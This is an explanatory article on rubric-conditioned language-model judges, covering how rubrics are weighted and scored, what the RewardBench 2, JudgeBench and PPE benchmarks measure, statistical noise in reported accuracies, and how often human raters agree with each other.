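# Rubric-conditioned LLM judges compared with human raters on preference benchmarks

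## What a rubric-conditioned judge is

A rubric-conditioned judge is a language model that evaluates answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Researchers use these judges to compare chatbots and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce answers that score well. In both uses the judge stands in for people, so its value depends on how often it picks the answer that people would have picked. A rubric is worth adding only if it makes the judge agree with people more often.

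### Judging without a rubric

Open-ended answers are hard to mark automatically. A program can run code against tests or check a sum, but a travel blog post has no single correct version. Older metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly when many different answers would be good. People can judge such answers, but this is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied a cheaper alternative, using a strong language model as the judge.

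Their main prompt sets up a plain judge, one with no rubric. The model receives a user's question and two answers, and must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It is told to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Some plain judges do less, such as the "vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), which only names the answer it prefers, with no explanation.

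A plain judge may well have some criteria in its prompt, but it has no explanation of what "helpful" or "deep" means for the particular question, no separate verdict on each quality, and no fixed rule for weighing one against another. The model settles all of this at once, and the explanation it writes may not describe how it reached the verdict.

This lets features that should not count, such as order and length, affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order. OpenAI's GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The researchers also padded 23 answers by putting a reworded copy of a numbered list in front of the original list, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer above the original in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. These models date from 2023,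 and people could not always tell the answers in the order test apart, so the figures probably overstate how often a current judge makes such errors on ordinary pairs. Written criteria are meant to prevent this kind of error.

### Pairs, scores and accuracy

The usual test item for a judge is a preference pair: a prompt with two answers and a label that marks one of them as better. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge picks the marked answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, write it as

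$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{I}[\hat z_i = z_i^*]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $\hat z_i$ is the judge's choice on pair $i$, $z_i^*$ is the label, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Tossing a coin gives 50%. Most of the evidence on rubric judges comes from four benchmarks (RewardBench 2, JudgeBench, PPE and RubricBench), and their labels do not all record a human preference, so high accuracy is not always agreement with people.

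A judge can compare answers pairwise or pointwise. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it scores each answer alone, and the scores are compared afterwards. Pointwise judging needs far fewer judgments when there are many answers, since ten answers to one prompt need only ten scores but make 45 pairs. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss a small difference between two good ones, and that absolute scores tend to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model is replaced.

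The other main competitor is the reward model, a model trained on preference data to score answers, usually with a single number. It works pointwise, scoring each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. It doesn't output reasons, so anyone who wants to know why it scored a long, confident answer above a short, correct one has to infer the reason from its behavior.

### What the criteria change

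The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) carries over a distinction from that field. A holistic rubric ends in one overall judgement. An analytic rubric has a separate scale for each quality, such as coherence or relevance, often from 1 to 5. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into statements that are either true of the answer or not. The plain judge is close to a holistic rubric. Most recent rubric judges use atomic criteria, because "does the answer contain exactly three points?" is easier for a model to answer than "how good is the structure, from 1 to 5?"

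Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, have a useful way of putting what the rubric does. Take a fixed judge model $J$, a prompt $p$ and an answer $x$. Adding a rubric $r$ gives an evaluator

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

and the same model with two different rubrics is two different evaluators. This matters for reading benchmark results, since a figure for "GPT-4o with a rubric" means little until one knows which rubric. It also means that a sensible-sounding rubric can produce a bad judge. In their example a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days, a chatbot tells a customer that the limit is 60, and the rubric requires answers to be helpful, factual and clear. The chatbot's answer is fluent, and a judge with that rubric may give it a high score. Nothing in the word "factual" sends the judge to the returns policy.

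That rubric is meant to be reused across many prompts. The documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave are reusable rubrics too. The alternative is to write a rubric for one prompt, as annotators did for every item in RubricBench. Each rubric has between two and ten yes/no criteria, which the annotators wrote from the prompt alone so that no criterion could favour an answer they already liked. They included requirements that the prompt only implies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks even if the user doesn't ask for them.

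Reusable rubrics take less work to write and need checking only once, but a flaw in one affects every judgment made with it, and they miss requirements specific to a prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with both reusable and prompt-specific rubrics. A fixed list with items such as "response is concise" produced worse models than rubrics written for each prompt. This result concerns training, not a judge's accuracy on pairs, but their explanation, that generic criteria overlook the requirements of the individual prompt, would apply to both.

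### The scoring formula

Once there is a rubric, the judge goes through it one criterion at a time and answers yes or no. A formula then turns the answers into a score. In the version of Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is a positive weight for the criterion's importance. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the answer meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. Given two answers, the one with the higher score wins.

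Fu and colleagues weight criteria from 1 to 3, with 3 for a core need and 1 for polish. Gunjal and colleagues use the same formula but label the criteria first, then convert the labels to weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". A rubric can also include things to avoid, provided its author phrases them so that a yes always counts in the response's favor ("The response avoids misinformation").

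The prompt "Explain blockchain to my grandparents in three points", adapted from a RubricBench example, might get two answers. Answer A makes three accurate points but is full of words like "hash" and "consensus protocol". Answer B is a warm, accurate explanation in plain words, with five points.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly three points | 3 | yes | no |
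| Has no unexplained jargon | 3 | no | yes |
| Is accurate | 3 | yes | yes |
| Is friendly | 1 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | 6/10 = 0.6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

B wins. Suppose the rubric's author then decides that the user was serious about the three points, and raises that weight from 3 to 5. The total weight is now 12, so A scores 8/12, or 0.67, and B scores 7/12, or 0.58. A now wins, although the answers and the verdicts on each criterion are the same.

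Only the criteria on which the two answers differ determine which one wins. A gets 3 for the three points, while B gets 3 for plain words and 1 for friendliness, so B wins by 4 to 3. A would win if the three points had a weight above 4. Accuracy doesn't affect the result because both answers are accurate and get the same 3 for it. The denominator doesn't affect it either, because it is the same for both answers. Gunjal and colleagues divide by it to make scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

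The formula is pointwise, meaning the judge can score A without seeing B. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores on the criteria always yield a preference between two answers, but a preference alone doesn't show which criteria either answer met. A judge can also use a rubric to compare answers directly. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one that compares the two answers on each criterion in turn and then combines the comparisons.

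### Three places to go wrong

A rubric judge can reach a wrong verdict because of which criteria are chosen, how they are checked, or how the checks are combined. The blockchain example can fail in any of these ways.

The choice of criteria can change which answer wins. The user didn't mention jargon in the prompt, so a rubric writer who sticks to what the user typed will leave that criterion out. A then scores 6/7 and B scores 4/7, and the judge picks the answer that the grandparents can't read, even though it checked every criterion correctly. Leaving out even the friendliness criterion, the least important of the four, gives both answers 6/9 and produces a tie. Extra criteria can do as much damage as missing ones. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list criteria that overlap, so that one quality counts twice, and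 criteria that favor the worse answer. They found that a carelessly generated rubric can leave a judge less accurate than no rubric.

A judge can also misapply a correct rubric. Suppose the judge model treats "hash" as an ordinary word and passes A on jargon. A's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and A wins easily. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes conditions such as format or length, where a model's verdict is close to deterministic, from qualities such as tone or helpfulness, where it is much less reliable. In the original example, the judge can reliably count to three, but friendliness is a matter of taste, and B's entire margin is the single point for friendliness.

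Combining the verdicts requires both weights and a rule that maps the verdicts to a score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats these as separate choices, and any set of weights can go with any rule. Many judges weight every criterion equally, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports that weights based on a model's own comparisons of importance raised accuracy on preference pairs by up to 5.79% over equal ones. The weighted sum also has a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation, in which an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the loss on easier ones. B did this to a small extent when it ignored the one explicit instruction about format in the prompt and won because of its charm. In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues skipped the formula by showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it settle on an overall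 score. That avoids setting numerical weights by hand, but the model then makes the trade-offs internally, where nobody can read them.

### From 2023 to 2026

LLM judges were given written criteria almost from the start. In March 2023, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of a quality such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. On a set of news summaries, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. In a study published three months later, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 without a rubric agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Judges without a rubric then became the standard tool. Meanwhile, other groups were training models specifically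 for judging. *FairJudge* (2026) names Prometheus, also from 2023, as a leading example of one that takes an explicit rubric.

Interest in rubrics grew in 2025, largely because reinforcement learning had worked well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and researchers wanted a similar way to train models on other tasks. In July, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turned each instruction into a list of objective requirements, each covering a single aspect of quality, and Gunjal and colleagues did much the same for medicine and science. In October, *OpenRubrics* (2025) derived criteria by contrasting answers that raters had chosen with answers they had rejected. Researchers in 2026 have been more suspicious of the rubrics themselves. Shen and colleagues split and filter the criteria that a model proposes, Fu and colleagues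 have the model write them from several people's perspectives, Roy and colleagues test how easily the criteria can be gamed, and RubricBench provides human-written rubrics as a standard for evaluating other rubrics.

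## What RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and PPE measure

To test whether a rubric brings a judge closer to people, one needs pairs of answers for which a person's choice is on record. Of these three benchmarks only PPE has such pairs, and only in one of its two parts. The other labels come from answer keys, test programs, language models, or simply from knowing which answers someone had set out to spoil. (The fourth benchmark, RubricBench, draws on two of these sets.)

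### PPE: users' votes and correct answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict how useful a reward model would be in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

PPE's preference part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or calls a tie. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these comparisons among 20 popular models, removed duplicates, personal details and harmful conversations, and took 16,038 of the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, and a little over half of the prompts are in English. Each pair has a single vote, from the user who wrote the prompt. That user knows best what they wanted, but nobody checked whether they had noticed mistakes in the answers.

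Accuracy here excludes votes for a tie, so chance is 50%. GPT-4o, the best single judge in the original tests, reached 67.7%, only about eight points above the 59.8% reached by a rule that always picks the longer answer. The gap was much wider when Frick and colleagues used the verdicts to rank the 20 models. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the users' own, compared with 0.34 for the length rule. Single votes are hard to predict, but much of the unpredictability cancels out over thousands of them.

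Length still accounts for some of the agreement. On pairs where the user chose the shorter answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 52.7%.

The correctness part of PPE relies on answers a program can check instead of human votes. Its questions come from five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (following instructions). Four fairly small models each answered a sample of the questions, 32 times per question. The researchers then removed most of the questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from one model.

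A reward model can score all 32. The main measure is how often its top choice is correct when it chooses from a random set of $K$ answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s\in S_K}\hat R(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $S_K$ is the set, $\hat R(s)$ is the score of answer $s$, and $g$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Choosing at random gives the share of correct answers, whatever $K$ is. A good reward model does better as $K$ grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer. It is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates, so the curve can turn down again.

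A pairwise judge would need 496 comparisons to compare each of 32 answers with every other. For pairwise judges, Frick and colleagues instead drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. This gives 12,775 pairs, on which random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%.

The length rule gets 46% of these pairs right, and only 31% of the programming ones, so judging by length lowers accuracy here even though it helps a judge match users' votes. The judge's prompt also matters more here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% with a prompt that has the judge work out its own answer first, and 59% with another standard prompt. The same change of prompt made a two-point difference on the users' votes.

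Frick and colleagues justify the correctness labels by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That's plausible for experts, but Arena voters may not be experts, and the researchers note that correctness and human preference don't always align.

### JudgeBench: one right answer, one wrong

*JudgeBench* (2024) uses only labels of this second kind, on the grounds that crowd votes are unreliable on hard questions. Ordinary raters can tell whether an answer follows the instructions and which style they prefer. Checking a proof or a program under time pressure is harder, and they may settle for the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible.

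The developers therefore rank following the instructions above correctness, and correctness above style, when deciding which answer is better. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but "Barcelona" is better because it at least tries to answer. If both replies try to answer, the correct one is preferred, even if it is badly written.

JudgeBench's pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answered several times, getting some attempts right and others wrong. The paper's rationale is that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their style is similar and a judge must rely mostly on the content. GPT-4o-mini then rechecked the answers, because the automatic checkers had marked some correct ones as wrong over formatting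 details. If these had stayed in, a judge could have picked out the "wrong" answer by its formatting.

JudgeBench has 350 pairs made from GPT-4o's answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. It also has 270 pairs made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Many papers use only the GPT-4o pairs, but some judges score very differently on the two sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs and 44.8% on the pairs made from its own answers.

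A judge choosing between two answers can score below 50% because the scoring rule is strict. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. It gets nothing if it contradicts itself or calls a tie twice.

JudgeBench gives chance as 50%, which is correct for a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order is swapped. A judge that guesses again after the swap is right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. This scoring probably partly explains why several models trained specifically as judges did so badly, such as PandaLM at 13% and JudgeLM-7B at 25%.

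It also complicates comparisons between kinds of judge. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't affect a reward model, so one that guesses at random still scores 50%. The same is true of a pointwise rubric judge, apart from ties. Such a judge may beat a plain pairwise judge on JudgeBench partly because its verdicts don't depend on the order, rather than because its criteria are good.

The benchmark mostly measures whether the judge can work out the answer. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions itself and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with o3-mini at its high setting judging 80.9% of pairs correctly. Solving and judging accuracy match less closely within subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. Still,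 a criterion like "reaches the correct result" will do little for a judge that doesn't know the correct result.

### RewardBench 2: six domains

To reduce overlap with other tests, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished questions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. In five of the six domains, the judge has to pick the one good answer to each prompt from a set of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

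| Domain | Prompts | The good answer | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree; people made spot checks |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | a program; people checked that quality didn't suffer |
| Math | 183 | is correct | a majority vote among models' answers; people checked every item |
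| Safety | 450 | complies or refuses as it should | GPT-4o with written rubrics; people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question that the user asked | the bad answers respond to altered prompts; people checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | is any one of several correct answers | people wrote and checked the items, with some help from AI |

People did not simply choose the answer they preferred in any of these domains, so each domain needs its own assessment of how closely the labels match what people would choose.

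The Focus labels are probably the most reliable. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers discuss its environmental effects, its influence on postwar diplomacy, and changes in American public opinion. Most users would surely prefer an answer to the question they asked. The Math labels are about as reliable, since people checked each one, but like JudgeBench's labels, they record correctness.

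Two language models assigned the Factuality labels, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the labels differed. This must have removed many labelling errors, but also many items that are hard for language models to judge. A language-model judge may therefore score higher here than it would on a random sample of factual questions.

With precise instructions, the label can conflict with people's taste. If the instruction is to avoid the letter "u", someone may well prefer an excellent answer that contains one to a weaker answer that doesn't. To reduce this conflict, the researchers took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that quality would be similar, and removed the most stringent word-level constraints, which did the most damage to answers that obeyed them. The remaining prompts suit a rubric that treats the constraint as decisive, because one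 that gives it the same weight as eight other qualities could easily choose the wrong answer.

The Safety labels depart furthest from what the person asking would choose. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The user presumably wanted the guide, but the answer labeled good refuses and the three labeled bad help. The labels reflect a policy on what models should do, although the researchers left out the categories where opinions differ most, such as subjective questions. GPT-4o made these labels by applying written rubrics, so a rubric judge with similar criteria has an advantage.

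Ties needs its own score because "best of four" makes no sense when several answers are equally good. To "Name a color of the rainbow" there are seven correct answers, and a judge shouldn't strongly prefer "red" to "green". Write $s_c$ for the scores of the correct answers and $s_w$ for those of the wrong ones. The first condition is that every correct answer beats every wrong one:

$$\min_c s_c > \max_w s_w$$

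The second is that the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers:

$$\min_c s_c - \max_w s_w > \max_c s_c - \min_c s_c$$

If a judge gives red 9, green 5 and brown 3, it passes the first condition but fails the second, because the gap of 2 is smaller than the spread of 4. If it gives green 8 instead, it passes both. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two conditions. The 25% chance level doesn't apply to Ties, because with seven correct answers and three wrong ones, random scores would meet the first condition once in 120 tries. A rubric of yes/no criteria should do well on this domain because it tends to give "red" and "green" identical scores, though identical scores are a problem in the other domains.

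The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. One Ties item therefore counts for almost as much as five Focus items, and a rubric that adds 12 points on the 160 precise-instruction prompts raises the overall score by 2 points. For language-model judges, Malik and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a rating of each from 1 to 10, and reported the better result for each model. Using only one of the prompts may give a lower baseline.

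### When the benchmarks disagree

Because the labels record different things, a judge can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy (%) of many judges and reward models on all of these sets, including the following five.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
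| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

QRM-Gemma scores 31 points higher than Starling on RewardBench 2 but more than 10 points lower on users' votes, where it is barely better than chance. Someone who wanted to approximate human raters and chose between these two reward models by their RewardBench 2 scores would choose the wrong one. The sets don't have to conflict, since the Skywork model leads this group on all four.

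Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's votes and 0.95 with accuracy on PPE's correctness part. Three of the 17 were very weak models included for contrast, the worst of which scored 6% on RewardBench 2. They raise the correlations because any two sensible tests will give such models low scores. Recalculating from the published scores without those three gives about 0.46 for votes and 0.81 for correctness. Among reasonably good reward models, RewardBench 2 is therefore a fair guide to which ones can identify the correct answer and a weak guide to which ones agree with users. These figures are rough, because the remaining 14 models are a small sample and share much of their training data.

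Only a gain on PPE's preference part is therefore direct evidence that a rubric judge has moved closer to ordinary users. A gain on JudgeBench could come from pairs on which most people would have chosen the wrong answer, making the judge more accurate but less like most people, which may be exactly what its users want. On RewardBench 2, getting twelve more Focus prompts right means something different from getting twelve more Safety prompts right, and an overall score doesn't show which happened.

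### How much of a difference is noise

If a judge has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 got 73.1% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right. The standard error at 73% is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27 / 350} \approx 0.024$, or 2.4 points, so the 95% interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from roughly 68% to 78%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, which is eight more correct pairs, too few to show that it is the better judge. The subject scores are much noisier. Coding has only 42 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 2.4 points, and the standard error at 60% accuracy is 7.6 points.

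Comparing a judge with and without a rubric is a little easier, because both versions see the same pairs and only the ones where their results differ count. If the rubric corrects $b$ errors and introduces $c$ new ones, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If a rubric corrects 35 verdicts on JudgeBench and makes 25 correct ones wrong, the gain is 2.9 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be luck. With 60 changed verdicts, the gain would have to be above 4 points for luck to be unlikely. Some of the differences in published tables are far smaller. When Fu and colleagues had a small model write rubrics from a single perspective, rubrics written from an educator's perspective scored 44.8% on JudgeBench and those from a domain expert's scored 44.5%, a difference of one pair.

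RewardBench 2 is larger, but its overall score weights every domain equally, so the small domains have a lot of influence. If a judge scores 75% in every domain and Ties is treated like the others, the overall score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. For a judge that scores 50% on the precise-instruction prompts, the standard error on those prompts alone is 4 points. PPE's preference part is by far the most precise, with a standard error of about 0.4 points for a judge that scores 68%. Its correctness part has nearly as many pairs, but they aren't independent because each prompt is shared by five of them, so the standard error is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

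These figures account only for chance variation in which items are in the benchmark, not for wrong labels or differences in set-up. GPT-4o scores 59.8% on JudgeBench in Wang and colleagues' table but 56.6% in the JudgeBench developers' own main test, probably because the prompt or the set of pairs was different.

### What a paper means by "PPE"

A single "PPE" score could be the score on the votes, the score on the correctness pairs, or an average of the two. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the parts separately. Their preference score for GPT-4o, 67.7%, is the same as the one Frick and colleagues published, so it presumably leaves out ties in the same way.

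Ties also explain why papers disagree about the size of the preference part. The full set has 16,038 votes, but accuracy is calculated without ties. Most judges' scores on the 321 Japanese votes are multiples of 1/217, so about a third of those votes must have been ties. A similar share overall would leave a little under 11,000 pairs, so papers that count about 10,200 have most likely dropped the ties.

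Including tied votes can lower a judge's score considerably, because a judge that must choose A or B can never match a tie. If a third of the votes are ties and each counts as an error, a judge that gets 68% of the decided pairs right scores 45% overall.

Fu and colleagues describe PPE as having more than 16,000 human preferences along with the correctness data, and they give one PPE score per judge. Their best score is 57.8%, which is lower than always picking the longer answer achieves on the votes, and several of their baselines score between 31% and 45%. The judge with 57.8% also gets 74.8% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, so its low PPE score more likely comes from counting as errors some cases that Frick and colleagues leave out, either users' ties or pairs where the rubric gives both answers the same score. Fu and colleagues are also strict on RewardBench 2, where they count an item as correct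 only if every good answer scores higher than every bad one, while Malik and colleagues give partial credit for tied ratings. The methods in Fu and colleagues' table can still be compared with each other if all of them faced the same rule, but the 57.8% can't be compared with GPT-4o's 67.7%.

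## How often human raters agree with each other

GPT-4o matches 67.7% of the decided votes in PPE. A second person wouldn't match every vote either, so the 32 points separating GPT-4o from a perfect score overstate the gap between the judge and people. Researchers need to measure how often human raters agree with each other to know how far a judge falls short of them. If two people agree on only 68% of such pairs, GPT-4o is about as good a stand-in for a user as another user would be, but if they agree on 90%, it is a poor one.

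In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench. They measured how often these raters agreed, defining agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 81% | 85% | 50% |
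| First turn, with ties | 63% | 66% | 33% |
| Second turn, without ties | 82% | 85% | 50% |
| Second turn, with ties | 67% | 66% | 33% |

The first row is the best known. Leaving out ties raises all the figures by 15 to 20 points, because the remaining pairs are those on which both raters had a clear preference. PPE's 67.7% also leaves out ties, so it is more comparable to the 81% than to the 63%. But the 67.7% and the 81% come from different raters and different answers, and agreement depends heavily on the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. Agreement between people presumably rises in the same way, so a benchmark with many closely matched answers needs its own human baseline.

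### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement includes the matches that two raters would get by luck. Cohen's kappa removes them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, but in their usual proportions. Suppose two raters check 100 answers against each of two criteria:

| Criterion | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Raw agreement | Kappa |
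|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its reasoning | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Is polite | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |

For the first criterion, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. For the second, each rater says yes to 90 of the 100 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, slightly above the observed 80%. The raters never call the same answer impolite, but the 80% figure alone doesn't show this.

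Preference pairs usually come in random order, so without ties $p_e$ is about 50% and kappa is roughly $2p_o - 1$. By this formula, the 81% agreement between Zheng and colleagues' raters gives a kappa of 0.62, and GPT-4o's 67.7% on PPE gives 0.35. The same agreement can give a higher kappa when ties are allowed. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement between experts on a set of MT-Bench comparisons with ties, and a kappa of 0.49 (Fleiss's version, which allows more than two raters). Without ties, 66% agreement would give a kappa of 0.32.

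Kappa is especially useful for single criteria, where one verdict is often much more common than the other. *PRBench* (2025) reports an average kappa on single criteria of 0.589 between experts and about 0.60 between its better LLM judges and the experts.

### One rater, a majority or an expert

A judge's score also depends on whose verdicts are used as the reference. Suppose every rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

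| | Matches one rater | Matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater of the same kind | 68% | 74% |
| A judge that is always right | 80% | 90% |

Suppose raters choose between two responses, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. The majority of three raters is right more often than any one of them, so it is easier to match. A judge that is exactly as accurate as one rater therefore matches the majority 74% of the time, and a researcher could mistake the six-point difference for evidence that the judge is better than a person.

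The same arithmetic explains how GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other. Let $q$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two people agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, but a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a person with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair and people agree 81% of the time, $q$ is 89%. If people are instead unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 81% of the time, but the best possible judge also agrees with them only 81% of the time. The highest possible agreement with individual votes on MT-Bench was therefore between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% may have left little room for improvement.

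Adding raters cancels random mistakes but leaves the ones that most raters share, such as missing an error in a long proof. This is why experts are used, but they disagree too. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts who scored ideas with the same written rubric still applied different assumptions and thresholds. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. When annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images, were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. The human baseline therefore depends on the raters and their instructions, and a vague task lowers it, making it easier for an LLM judge to match.

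Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a very vague task in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. Their judge had to decide which of two moves by an AI moderator would help a three-person group chat more, with saying nothing counted as a move. They collected four human votes on each of 50 moments from real chats. With their first rubric, the judge's kappa against the human majority was only 0.29.

After studying the disagreements, they concluded that the annotators assessed the state of the conversation before judging the moderator's timing. They rewrote the rubric to make the judge do the same, classifying the chat as productive, confused, stalled or one of three other states before looking at either move. The new rubric also capped a message's score for faults such as misdescribing the discussion. Kappa rose to 0.70, and raw agreement with the majority reached 80%.

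The revised judge matched individual votes 66% of the time, while the annotators matched each other only 47% of the time, but this doesn't make the judge a better rater than a person. The annotators seem to have had just two options, in which case 47% is no better than tossing coins. Someone who saw four coin tosses and named the more common side would match 69% of them on average. The judge didn't see the votes, but Liu and colleagues appear to have revised the rubric on the same 50 moments they used to report its success. Still, the judge matched every majority of three or four votes, and its ten misses were all on moments where the panel had no majority. This is encouraging, but it needs to be repeated on new moments.

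### Judges that agree with each other

Human votes are expensive, so researchers sometimes check an LLM judge against other LLM judges instead. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is safe, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4, scored each answer on three qualities. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

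| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the judges reach 88% of the human figure. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, they reach only 58% and 66%. The judges still agree with each other on these criteria about as well as people do, so their scores share a pattern that is absent from the human scores.

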